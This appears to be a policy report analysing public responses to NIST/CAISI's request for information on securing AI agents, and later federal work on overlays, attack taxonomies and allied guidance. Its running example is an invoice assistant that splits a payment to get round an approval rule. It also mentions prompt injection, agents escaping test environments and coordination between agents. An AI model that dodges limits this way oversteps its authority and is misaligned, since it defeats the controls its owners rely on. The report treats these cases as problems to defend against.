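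For the split payment, an incident record would be more useful than a vulnerability database, because there was no attack to describe. If the record included the approval rule, what the assistant did and how the owner found out, other companies could check whether their own limits apply to each payment or to the total owed on an invoice. Reports of near-misses would help in the same way. But companies need to agree on what to report before anyone can compare their numbers, and the phrase "explicit or implicit" lets each operator decide much of that. Published worked cases, like the seven examples in SP 800-61 but without an attacker, would probably make their reports more consistent.

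## What did respondents want government to do?

In the abstract of CAISI's summary, Riggs and colleagues named three roles for government: guiding implementation, helping with information sharing, and promoting standards. None of these would oblige anyone to do anything, and neither would publishing worked cases. Several respondents asked for more, including purchasing rules, clearer liability and compulsory incident reports. The abstract mentions none of these, although its list of roles may not be complete.

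### Adding to the existing frameworks

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of creating a separate regime for agents. They attribute it to Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, USTelecom, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. These respondents wanted overlays or profiles, which adapt a general publication to one kind of system, for publications including the AI Risk Management Framework, SP 800-53 and the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing cyber risk.

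For example, an overlay to SP 800-53 could require an invoice assistant to have its own account, a payment limit, and a log of what it read before each payment.

The case for this approach is mostly practical. Companies have trained staff, hired auditors and written contracts around these publications, and a second regime would make them repeat much of that work. Even respondents who wanted stricter rules agreed. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' comment (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), called for updating existing frameworks where they fall short rather than inventing "a new security philosophy".

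An overlay can inherit assumptions that don't hold for agents. Siskind and colleagues noted that SP 800-53 assumes an organization can trace each action to a specific actor, which is difficult when agents create other agents. Mallah warned that agents certified one by one could still behave dangerously as a group. Both still wanted NIST to build on its existing publications. Support for overlays doesn't show whether a respondent thought overlays should be optional.

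NIST had already begun writing overlays for agents under its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project. Siskind and colleagues complained that the overlays were unfinished in early 2026, when federal agencies were already deploying agents, and asked for interim guidance.

### The case for voluntary guidance

Trade groups argued that nobody yet knows which defenses work best, so a mandate written now could lock companies into worse ones. TechNet warned that rigid or early mandates "could freeze security approaches in place", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The two banking associations asked for voluntary guidance that favors no particular technology and includes practical examples. BSA wanted NIST to study how to verify agents' identities and document what they are authorized to do.

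These groups also wanted guidance to vary with risk. CCIA thought people should have to approve financial transfers but not routine work such as comparing documents, because approving every action would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. That benefit could be large. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Consumer Technology Association cited annual revenue of $450 billion to $650 billion by 2030.

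TechNet and CCIA both cited aviation, where regulators have moved toward specifying the results an aircraft must achieve instead of how to build it. The example supports rules based on outcomes, but it doesn't support making them voluntary, because aircraft makers have to follow aviation rules. Such rules also require a way to measure the outcome, and CCIA itself wrote that methods for evaluating agents were "in their infancy". For now, an inspector could more easily check a rule about method, such as giving every agent its own login, than a rule that agents must resist hijacking.

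The Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted government to remove obstacles. It asked NIST to encourage an antitrust safe harbor, meaning legal protection for companies that work together on AI safety and security. Antitrust agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were considering new ones. The institute also wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. These could show which rules work before government applies them generally.

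### Requirements, incentives and liability

Siskind and colleagues focused mainly on the government's own agents. They argued that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone let the agent do something it should never have been able to do. They recommended a method from Idaho National Laboratory that starts with the outcomes an organization can't accept and works backward to find what could cause them. The owner of the invoice assistant might decide that the assistant must never be able to empty the company's account, then look for every way that could happen and block each one.

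Respondents wanted NIST to add minimum engineering requirements for agents to SP 800-160, on building secure systems, and SP 800-218, on secure software development. The requirements would cover which actions an agent may take, how it uses tools, how developers control changes to it, and how operators contain it. Federal purchasing rules would then require vendors to comply. Agencies would have to test agents before authorizing them and again after significant updates. CAISI would set up a national testing service, probably with the Department of Energy's laboratories, for agencies without the staff to test agents themselves.

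This proposal requires much less new authority than regulating every agent, because the government would only be setting terms for its own purchases. Siskind and colleagues supported it partly with a study of ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons that give agents new abilities. In that study, the security firm Koi found that 824 of about 10,700 add-ons, or nearly 8 percent, were malicious. This is good evidence of a supply-chain problem, but it doesn't show how many of the AI agents the government uses rely on such add-ons.

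The computing research groups CRA and CCC asked NIST to explore incentives for building in security from the start but didn't specify any (Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues, 2026, *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*). NIST can't offer tax credits or protection from lawsuits, so the strongest incentives would have to come from Congress or customers.

Greenstadt and colleagues were more specific about what NIST could do without legal force. They said it could turn "human in the loop" into testable practices. For coding agents, these would include naming the people responsible, requiring approval for AI-written changes, documenting where those changes came from, and defining when human oversight is adequate.

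Mallah, writing for the Future of Life Institute, considered clear liability the best way to get companies to adopt security practices, and asked NIST to work with legal authorities to clarify that existing negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud laws already apply to companies whose agents cause harm. This wouldn't necessarily require new legislation. Mallah also supported the principle behind an Ohio bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood and stop companies from using underfunded AI subsidiaries to avoid paying for damage.

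With clearer liability, the maker of an invoice assistant would know that a customer can sue, but not which precautions are enough. So clearer liability would work better alongside a security standard. Mallah wanted federal procurement rules to set a minimum standard, and wanted assessments by people with no commercial interest in the agent.

Mallah also called for mandatory, lightweight incident reports from organizations above a certain size or level of capability. Companies have reasons to hide failures, so voluntary reports would give the government an incomplete picture. The definition of a reportable incident would matter, because requiring reports of every minor error, such as a misread invoice, would make serious cases hard to find.

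Hayum and colleagues, at the Center for a New American Security, mostly asked CAISI to do research and coordinate others. They wanted it to help develop open standards for verifying agents' identities and a shared list of warning signs. The list would be modeled on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' methods. They also proposed voluntary guidelines for keeping limited records of agents' behavior for a minimum period, such as 30 days. Privacy concerns and customers' wishes push companies to keep less, but 30 days may be too short to trace a delayed attack on an agent's memory.

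### Credentials for the strongest cyber capabilities

The Foundation for American Innovation proposed controlling who can use the most powerful cyber capabilities. An agent that finds security flaws can help a hospital fix its network or a criminal break into it. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests may block the hospital's security team, and a criminal may still find wording that the model accepts.

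The foundation therefore wanted access to depend partly on who is asking. AI developers already ran such programs, but each had its own opaque criteria, and approval by one company didn't carry over to another. The foundation wanted CAISI to develop a standard credential based on attributes such as traceability, expertise and internal controls. A hospital's security team could then prove its qualifications once and use the credential with several developers.

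A shared credential could spare legitimate defenders repeated applications and make it harder for developers to turn them away arbitrarily. It could also exclude capable people without institutional backing, such as independent researchers who find flaws in their spare time. A mistaken approval would also be more serious, because it could give the wrong person access to several companies' systems at once.

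The credential also couldn't control access to a model that people can download and run themselves. Hayum and colleagues noted a similar limit in their plan for verifying agents, because someone who runs an open model locally can change any part of it and misrepresent what it is. The case for credentials is therefore strongest when the best closed models are well ahead of the open ones. It would help to know how often existing access programs reject qualified defenders, how often they admit attackers, and how long open models take to catch up.

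### Could voluntary standards shut out small firms?

ACT | The App Association (2026) warned that government programs often unintentionally exclude small software developers. A program may be open to everyone but designed for participants with compliance staff and large security budgets.

The association gave the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification as an example, citing a February 2026 Reuters report that high compliance costs, too few auditors and uncertainty about the rules were leading some small suppliers to consider leaving the defense industry. It asked CAISI for templates and a basic set of practices that most developers could afford, with stricter expectations for agents with more power. It also opposed requiring companies to disclose trade secrets to be considered trustworthy.

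This would help a small firm whose agent only summarizes documents. It would do less for a three-person company that makes an invoice assistant, because an agent that can move money would probably fall into the stricter tier. It makes sense to base the rules on risk, because a stolen payment does the same damage no matter who made the software. But a company that small would need cheaper ways to comply, such as shared tests or ready-made controls.

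Wallsten and Oh Lam warned that a voluntary NIST standard is likely to become binding in practice through procurement, negligence suits and insurance, and that the firm whose design NIST chooses could gain a lasting advantage.

The evidence is strongest for procurement. The defense certification checks many contractors against SP 800-171, a NIST publication that private companies must follow only because their contracts require it. Siskind and colleagues wanted to use the same method for agents. CCIA opposed prescriptive rules but wanted the government to use its purchasing power to promote secure-by-design systems. The law firm Pillsbury expected NIST's work on agents to influence procurement and companies' checks on their suppliers. A developer that sells only to consumers could still ignore procurement terms unless app stores or other large companies it depends on adopted them.

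The negligence argument is plausible but less certain. Suppose NIST recommends that software check each new payee against a supplier list. The maker of an invoice assistant leaves out the check, and a customer loses $5,000. The customer's lawyer could cite the recommendation as evidence of what a careful developer does. But a court could decide that another precaution was good enough, and the sales contract may limit what the customer can recover.

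Regulators and legislatures can also give a voluntary framework legal weight. CCIA cited a Federal Trade Commission article on how NIST's Cybersecurity Framework fits with the commission's data security enforcement. The Box Commons noted that Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a defense to companies that complied with a recognized risk framework. A company may then follow the framework for legal protection.

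There is less evidence that insurers would make a standard binding. If The Box Commons is right that insurers need standard measurements, they may welcome a NIST standard, but they wouldn't necessarily require companies to follow it. Court decisions that cite NIST's guidance on agents, or lower insurance premiums for companies that follow it, would be better evidence than predictions.

Whether one firm gains a lasting advantage depends on what NIST standardizes. If NIST required agents to use names based on web domains, GoDaddy would benefit, but so would other domain sellers. A firm that helped design an open standard might get a head start, but competitors could build compatible products. The advantage would last longer if the standard depended on one firm's patents or on a registry that only one company could run.

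Wallsten and Oh Lam didn't think anyone could currently capture the process, because the filings came from companies at many layers of the industry and no layer was concentrated enough for one firm to dominate. But they gave no market shares, and a long list of commenters doesn't show that each layer is competitive. They also wrote that only ACT had directly raised the effect on competition. TechNet did touch on it by asking for compatible identity systems so that new companies aren't locked out, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

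### Do buyers reward security?

Much of the case for leaving security to the market depends on customers noticing how secure a product is. Hayum and colleagues expected that if buyers could verify who had made an agent and check that developer's record, developers of unreliable or insecure agents would lose business, creating a "race to the top". Greenstadt and colleagues were more pessimistic, writing that companies routinely give security a much lower priority than an application's capabilities.

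OpenClaw grew rapidly despite being insecure, which supports the pessimists. But early users of a free, open-source assistant may be unusually willing to take risks, so a bank may behave differently. Hayum and colleagues also noted that some business customers look for AI services that promise not to store their data. These customers reward a protection that a company can promise in a contract, but they have a much harder time comparing how well two agents resist hijacking.

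Even well-informed buyers may not care enough about harm to other people. If a hijacked invoice assistant sends malicious messages to suppliers, its owner may lose little while the suppliers pay for the cleanup.

Researchers could test the market argument by publishing comparable security results for competing agents and seeing whether sales or prices change. If buyers switch to safer products, better information may solve much of the problem. If they don't, or if most losses fall on people who didn't buy the agents, the case for liability or minimum requirements is stronger.

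### Is the science ready for requirements?

TechNet and Mallah both thought the technology was changing quickly, but they drew opposite conclusions. TechNet feared that early mandates would preserve bad methods. Mallah wanted advanced agents treated as "untrusted by default" until they were verified, fearing that guidance based on today's agents would be out of date by the time it took effect.

Both are partly right, because some controls are much better understood than others. Mallah described permission limits and records of an agent's actions as conceptually mature but badly underused. But nobody had a validated way to detect harmful coordination between agents. The Frontier Model Forum called the whole field "nascent" and wanted CAISI to develop repeatable ways to measure reliability and resistance to prompt injection.

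NIST could support separate credentials, action logs and payment limits now with more confidence than it could set a maximum attack success rate. Agencies could also require a test without setting a pass mark. That would produce comparable evidence but do little to stop someone from buying an agent that did badly.

The most useful evidence would come from testing the same controls on several generations of agents, with attackers who adapt to the controls. A control that keeps reducing harm as models change is a good candidate for a requirement. TechNet's warning applies to controls that soon stop working or block a lot of legitimate work.

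### Who bears the cost?

Any fixed cost of compliance falls hardest on small companies. A $50,000 assessment, for example, would take 5 percent of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $1 million, but 0.005 percent for one that brings in $1 billion.

Doing nothing also leads to losses, which may fall on a customer whose money disappears or a stranger whose system an agent damages. Liability would shift some of those losses to developers and deployers. ACT accepted a similar principle in the policy statement attached to its comment, calling for incentives for those best able to reduce a risk. For a prompt injection, the party best able to do so could be the model's developer, the company that connected the model to a bank account, or the customer who turned off a safeguard.

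Rules meant for industry can also burden researchers. Greenstadt and colleagues described a university system that was considering "AI Risk Officers", who would have to approve AI research in advance. They worried that universities would struggle to find qualified people for the job and that whole fields could stagnate. But they also thought a lack of regulation could let companies selling opaque systems exploit the public.

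Some proposals would reduce the total cost instead of shifting it from one party to another. CCIA wanted the government to support open-source evaluation tools, partly to help smaller companies. Siskind and colleagues proposed a national testing service for federal agencies. It could also help small vendors if CAISI opened it to them, though taxpayers might then pay for tests that mainly benefit private companies.

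To compare these options, policymakers would need to know how much compliance costs companies of different sizes, how many small firms leave a market after new rules take effect, and how much loss each safeguard prevents. The defense certification could provide some data on the first two. Estimating prevented losses would require much better incident data than companies now share.

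## Which later work drew on the responses?

NIST doesn't have to say how it used the comments, so anyone who wants to know whether they had any influence has to compare them with what federal agencies published later.

### What counts as evidence

The best evidence would be a statement by the authors of a later document that they had used the responses, ideally naming particular comments.

Shared content is weaker evidence, though it is stronger when the content is unusual. If CAISI published a standard credential for cyber defenders, the Foundation for American Innovation's comment would be a likely source, because few others proposed one. A recommendation of least privilege could have come from almost any security textbook. A later publication date shows only that the authors could have read the responses.

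Agencies also plan their work well ahead, so a document from autumn 2026 may carry out a plan from 2025. The fairest test in such cases is to compare versions from before and after the comments. Similar wording can also mislead, because CAISI's staff wrote the questions and a phrase in one of their later documents may come from the request rather than a response.

The responses may have had an effect even if no later work cites them. Staff may have learned from comments without recording it, or a comment may have persuaded them to drop a bad idea, which would leave no document to find.

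The summary by Riggs and colleagues describes the responses and is the only publication that certainly used them. Six other pieces of federal work may also have drawn on them.

| Work | First made public | Strongest link to the responses |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 overlays for agents | August 2025 | They match the most common request, but NIST planned them first |
| Agent identity project | February 5, 2026 | Weak: it began before comments closed and had its own consultation |
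| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 17, 2026 | NIST invited responses as input, but announced the initiative before comments closed |
| Allied guidance on adopting agents | May 2026 | Some of the advice is similar |
| Key practices on incidents | October 2026 | They fill a gap that two respondents described |
| Draft taxonomy of attacks | November 9, 2026 | It shares an author with CAISI's summary, but NIST named other sources |

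### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, with 20 days left in the comment period. CAISI runs this program of standards work and research with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other agencies. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gave mostly commercial reasons for the program. It said that if people can't trust agents, and agents can't work with one another or with outside services, companies may adopt them slowly and build incompatible products.

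NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three strands:

- **Standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use in its own standards. It also works with other agencies to keep the United States influential in international standards bodies.
- **Protocols.** These are the shared formats through which agents reach tools, data and each other. NIST looks for obstacles to making them compatible, and NSF pays for work on open-source projects, including their security.
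- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests. It wants the tests to inform the design of protocols and to help consumers compare products.

That last aim resembles what several respondents wanted from CAISI, but NIST had published it before most of them could have influenced it.

CAISI also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI, with a focus on agents, and intended to use them to choose specific projects. People had until March 20 to register interest. The law firm Pillsbury noted that finance was one of the sectors and advised institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards affected purchasing requirements and supervision.

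The sessions make the influence of the written comments harder to trace. A bank could ask for finance-specific guidance in a March comment and again in an April session. If CAISI later published such guidance, no outsider could tell whether the comment or the session had persuaded it.

The responses can't explain why the initiative exists or why it has these three strands, although a few early comments may have arrived before the launch. They could still have affected what the initiative produced. NIST told the public that responding to the request was a way "to shape the Initiative", and promised research, guidelines and other products in the following months. NIST clearly stated that it intended to use the responses, but this doesn't show that it did.

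### Overlays for agents

The Technology Policy Institute found that the most common request in the docket was to extend NIST's existing frameworks. NIST already had a project under way to do this for SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the project in August 2025, nearly five months before CAISI's Request for Information. It proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI developers, single agents and multi-agent systems.

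NIST had already proposed the overlays that Amazon, Microsoft and others asked for, so their requests didn't start the project, though they may have strengthened the case for it inside NIST. At least some respondents knew about the proposal, since Siskind and colleagues complained that the overlays weren't finished.

In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) explained how it would build the overlays:

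1. Take each attack in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and find the SP 800-53 controls that help against it.
2. Identify the controls that an organization should already have. NIST assumes that the organization has adopted the catalog's "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic damage.
3. Adapt the selected controls to the kind of AI in question.

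Each entry would give the control, the stage of the system's life where it applies, the adapted advice and the identifier of the attack it addresses.

The outline applies this method only to predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will break down or ranks job applicants. Its draft entry on least privilege mainly covers restricting the model to authorized users. With an invoice assistant, the harder problem is limiting what the model itself can reach, such as the bank account or the list of suppliers. So NIST will have to write much of the advice for agents from scratch, even where the control has the same name.

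The method starts from attacks, so it may also miss some of the harm that respondents worried about. When the invoice assistant splits a $3,000 payment to avoid the approval rule, nobody has attacked it, so the taxonomy may have no entry to derive a control from. Anthropic had warned NIST that the taxonomy leaves out failures caused by design flaws, and an overlay built from it could have the same gap. NIST could avoid this by starting from failures as well as attacks. It asked reviewers of the outline to point out gaps and said it was open to adding controls that SP 800-53 doesn't contain.

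The overlays pose a different problem for small companies, because NIST assumes that users already have a cybersecurity program and the moderate baseline in place. A bank probably does, but a business with four employees and an invoice assistant almost certainly doesn't. ACT had asked for an affordable set of basic practices, which an overlay on top of a large catalog doesn't provide. NIST said it would revisit the assumption about the baseline.

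NIST planned five volumes of overlays, with the one on agents last. It meant to publish drafts of the first two, an overview and the volume on predictive AI, by the fiscal quarter that ended on June 30, 2026. The other drafts would follow through 2026 and 2027, and NIST would finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists no draft of any volume. NIST updated the page on October 20 to change the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, in line with the president's order on "super intelligence". The newest document there was still the January outline, and NIST still described the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed. NIST had apparently missed its first deadline by almost four months.

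Once a draft for agents appears, readers can compare it with the 2025 concept paper. A requirement that every log entry identify both the agent and the person it acts for would match the OpenID Foundation's comment, and controls on the behavior of groups of agents would match Mallah's comment. Either match would be better evidence of the docket's influence than the existence of the overlays, but would not prove that NIST took the idea from the docket.

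### The new taxonomy of attacks

On November 9, NIST published a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), also known as SP 2400-102. Its five authors include Apostol Vassilev and Maia Hamin of NIST and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. The draft classifies attacks by the kind of machine learning involved, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also describes defenses and defines the field's terms.

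NIST (2026) announced in a bulletin that the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index of them. The index lets readers cite a particular attack precisely, which could help with several problems that respondents raised. If two companies report that someone corrupted an agent's memory, a shared label makes it easier to tell whether they mean the same attack. The database of AI vulnerabilities that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed would need such labels.

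Some circumstantial evidence links the draft to the responses. The request cited the previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), and described it as a guide to attacks on machine learning generally. After the comments came in, NIST produced an edition that concentrates on agents. Hamin, who co-wrote the draft, also co-wrote CAISI's summary of the responses and so knew them well.

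The shared author is weak evidence of a connection, because Hamin had also co-written the 2025 edition, months before the request. All five people who wrote the new draft had worked on the old one. The team could have turned to agents because attacks on them had become a major research subject. NIST's bulletin supports this explanation. In it, NIST says the report followed an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and research by its own specialists, and doesn't mention the responses. Some of those experts may have responded to the request, and some responses may have led the team to useful papers, but no public evidence shows that either happened.

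The draft is open for comment until December 18, so respondents can still point out anything they think it misses. Their influence may be easier to trace this time because readers will be able to compare the draft with the final version, whereas the request contained only questions.

Comments on the draft could affect more than the taxonomy itself. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards and future practice guides, and the overlay project's method starts from it. If NIST uses the new edition for the agent overlays, an attack missing from the taxonomy could also be missing from the controls. In October, before the draft came out, the overlay project still relied on the 2025 edition.

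### The allied guidance

Cybersecurity agencies outside NIST published the fullest government advice on deploying agents. In May 2026, CISA and the NSA issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. It sorts the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behavior, structure and accountability.

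The agencies agreed with most respondents that organizations should fit agents into their existing security arrangements. TechInformed reported that the agencies' advice follows zero trust architecture and doesn't add a separate layer of controls for AI. The agencies recommend, for example, that agents prove their identity to each other and to the services they use, and that operators keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse access to any others. The OpenID Foundation and other identity specialists had given NIST similar advice in March.

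The agencies were much more cautious than industry about what agents should do. They advised organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. That advice would rule out an assistant that reads a company's mail and pays its bills, however good its controls were. CCIA, by contrast, would let agents transfer money if a person approved each transfer.

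The agencies also suggested that organizations consider reducing or eliminating a repetitive task before giving it to an agent. This is sensible advice, though companies that sell agents unsurprisingly didn't focus on it in their comments.

The difference partly reflects the agencies' jobs. CISA and the NSA are held accountable for break-ins at power companies and on military networks, so they have good reason to prefer a delayed deployment to a compromised one. CAISI, in its request, treated slow adoption as a problem in itself. A company that reads both may get conflicting signals from the same government, at least until NIST says which controls would make a higher-risk use acceptable.

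There is little reason to think the guidance came from the docket. NIST isn't among its authors, and the agencies don't mention the request when they explain the guidance's purpose and authorship. CISA and the NSA could have read the public comments, but the guidance was issued within three months of the comment deadline, which left little time for six agencies in five countries to agree on a text. The advice that overlaps with the comments is also standard among security specialists. The most distinctive recommendation, to keep agents away from sensitive work, conflicts with what most of industry asked for.

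### The missing guideline

As of early December 2026, nine months after comments closed, CAISI has not published a guideline dedicated to agent security, although NIST (2026) said in January that the responses would inform such guidelines.

Of NIST's publications, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with NSA and CISA, comes closest to drawing on the responses. It resembles them in a footnote, where the agencies quote the federal definition of an incident that Anthropic and Microsoft had criticized and explain how their new term "control incident" differs. They give unauthorized financial transactions as an example of what the new term can cover.

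CAISI's staff had seen this specific problem described in the docket. But the summer's escapes from test environments gave the agencies a more immediate reason to address it, and they could have arrived at the same definition even if nobody had answered the request. The agencies' definition of an agent also follows the request's, but that shows only that staff reused their own text. At most, the responses may have helped CAISI's staff see the problem before the escapes made it urgent.

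None of NIST's new documents sets out which limits, logs and approvals are enough for an agent that handles money, such as an invoice assistant. The taxonomy describes attacks, the key practices are mostly for AI laboratories, and the overlays don't exist yet. An owner who followed the allied guidance would not use the assistant for payments at all.

Companies are already adopting AI agents. TechInformed cited a prediction by the research firm Gartner that up to 40 percent of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent in 2025. Even if that prediction is too high, many companies will have chosen their controls before NIST recommends any, and changing them later will cost more.

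NIST hasn't given a reason for the delay. Even so, CAISI may have used the responses in research and tests that it hasn't published. Its small budget and repeated changes of director may also have slowed the work, or its staff may have decided that the science wasn't ready.

### The reported move to the White House

CAISI may soon have fewer senior people to write the guideline. On October 12, the news site The Information reported that the Trump administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters couldn't immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment, and it isn't publicly clear whether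 the move has happened.

The White House was already involved in running the center. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage it six months earlier, which would have been around April, soon after comments closed. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

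Those decisions mostly concern the most powerful models. CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing such models before release, and officials working on that from the White House would probably have less time for questions like how a company should limit an invoice assistant. The center would also lose their experience. If any of the three worked on the request, that would include knowledge of the comments that a short summary can't replace.

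The move could also help, because Cairncross's job is national cybersecurity policy and the government needs rules for its own AI agents. Officials close to him could turn technical advice into requirements for federal agencies faster than NIST could by publishing it and waiting for others to adopt it. That would suit Siskind and colleagues better than it would suit the trade groups that asked for voluntary guidance.

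NIST's overlays and taxonomy should continue whoever runs CAISI, because they are mainly the work of the Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own staff and was working on both before the request. The promised guideline on agent security is more vulnerable, because it depends on CAISI itself and has no public draft that someone else could finish.
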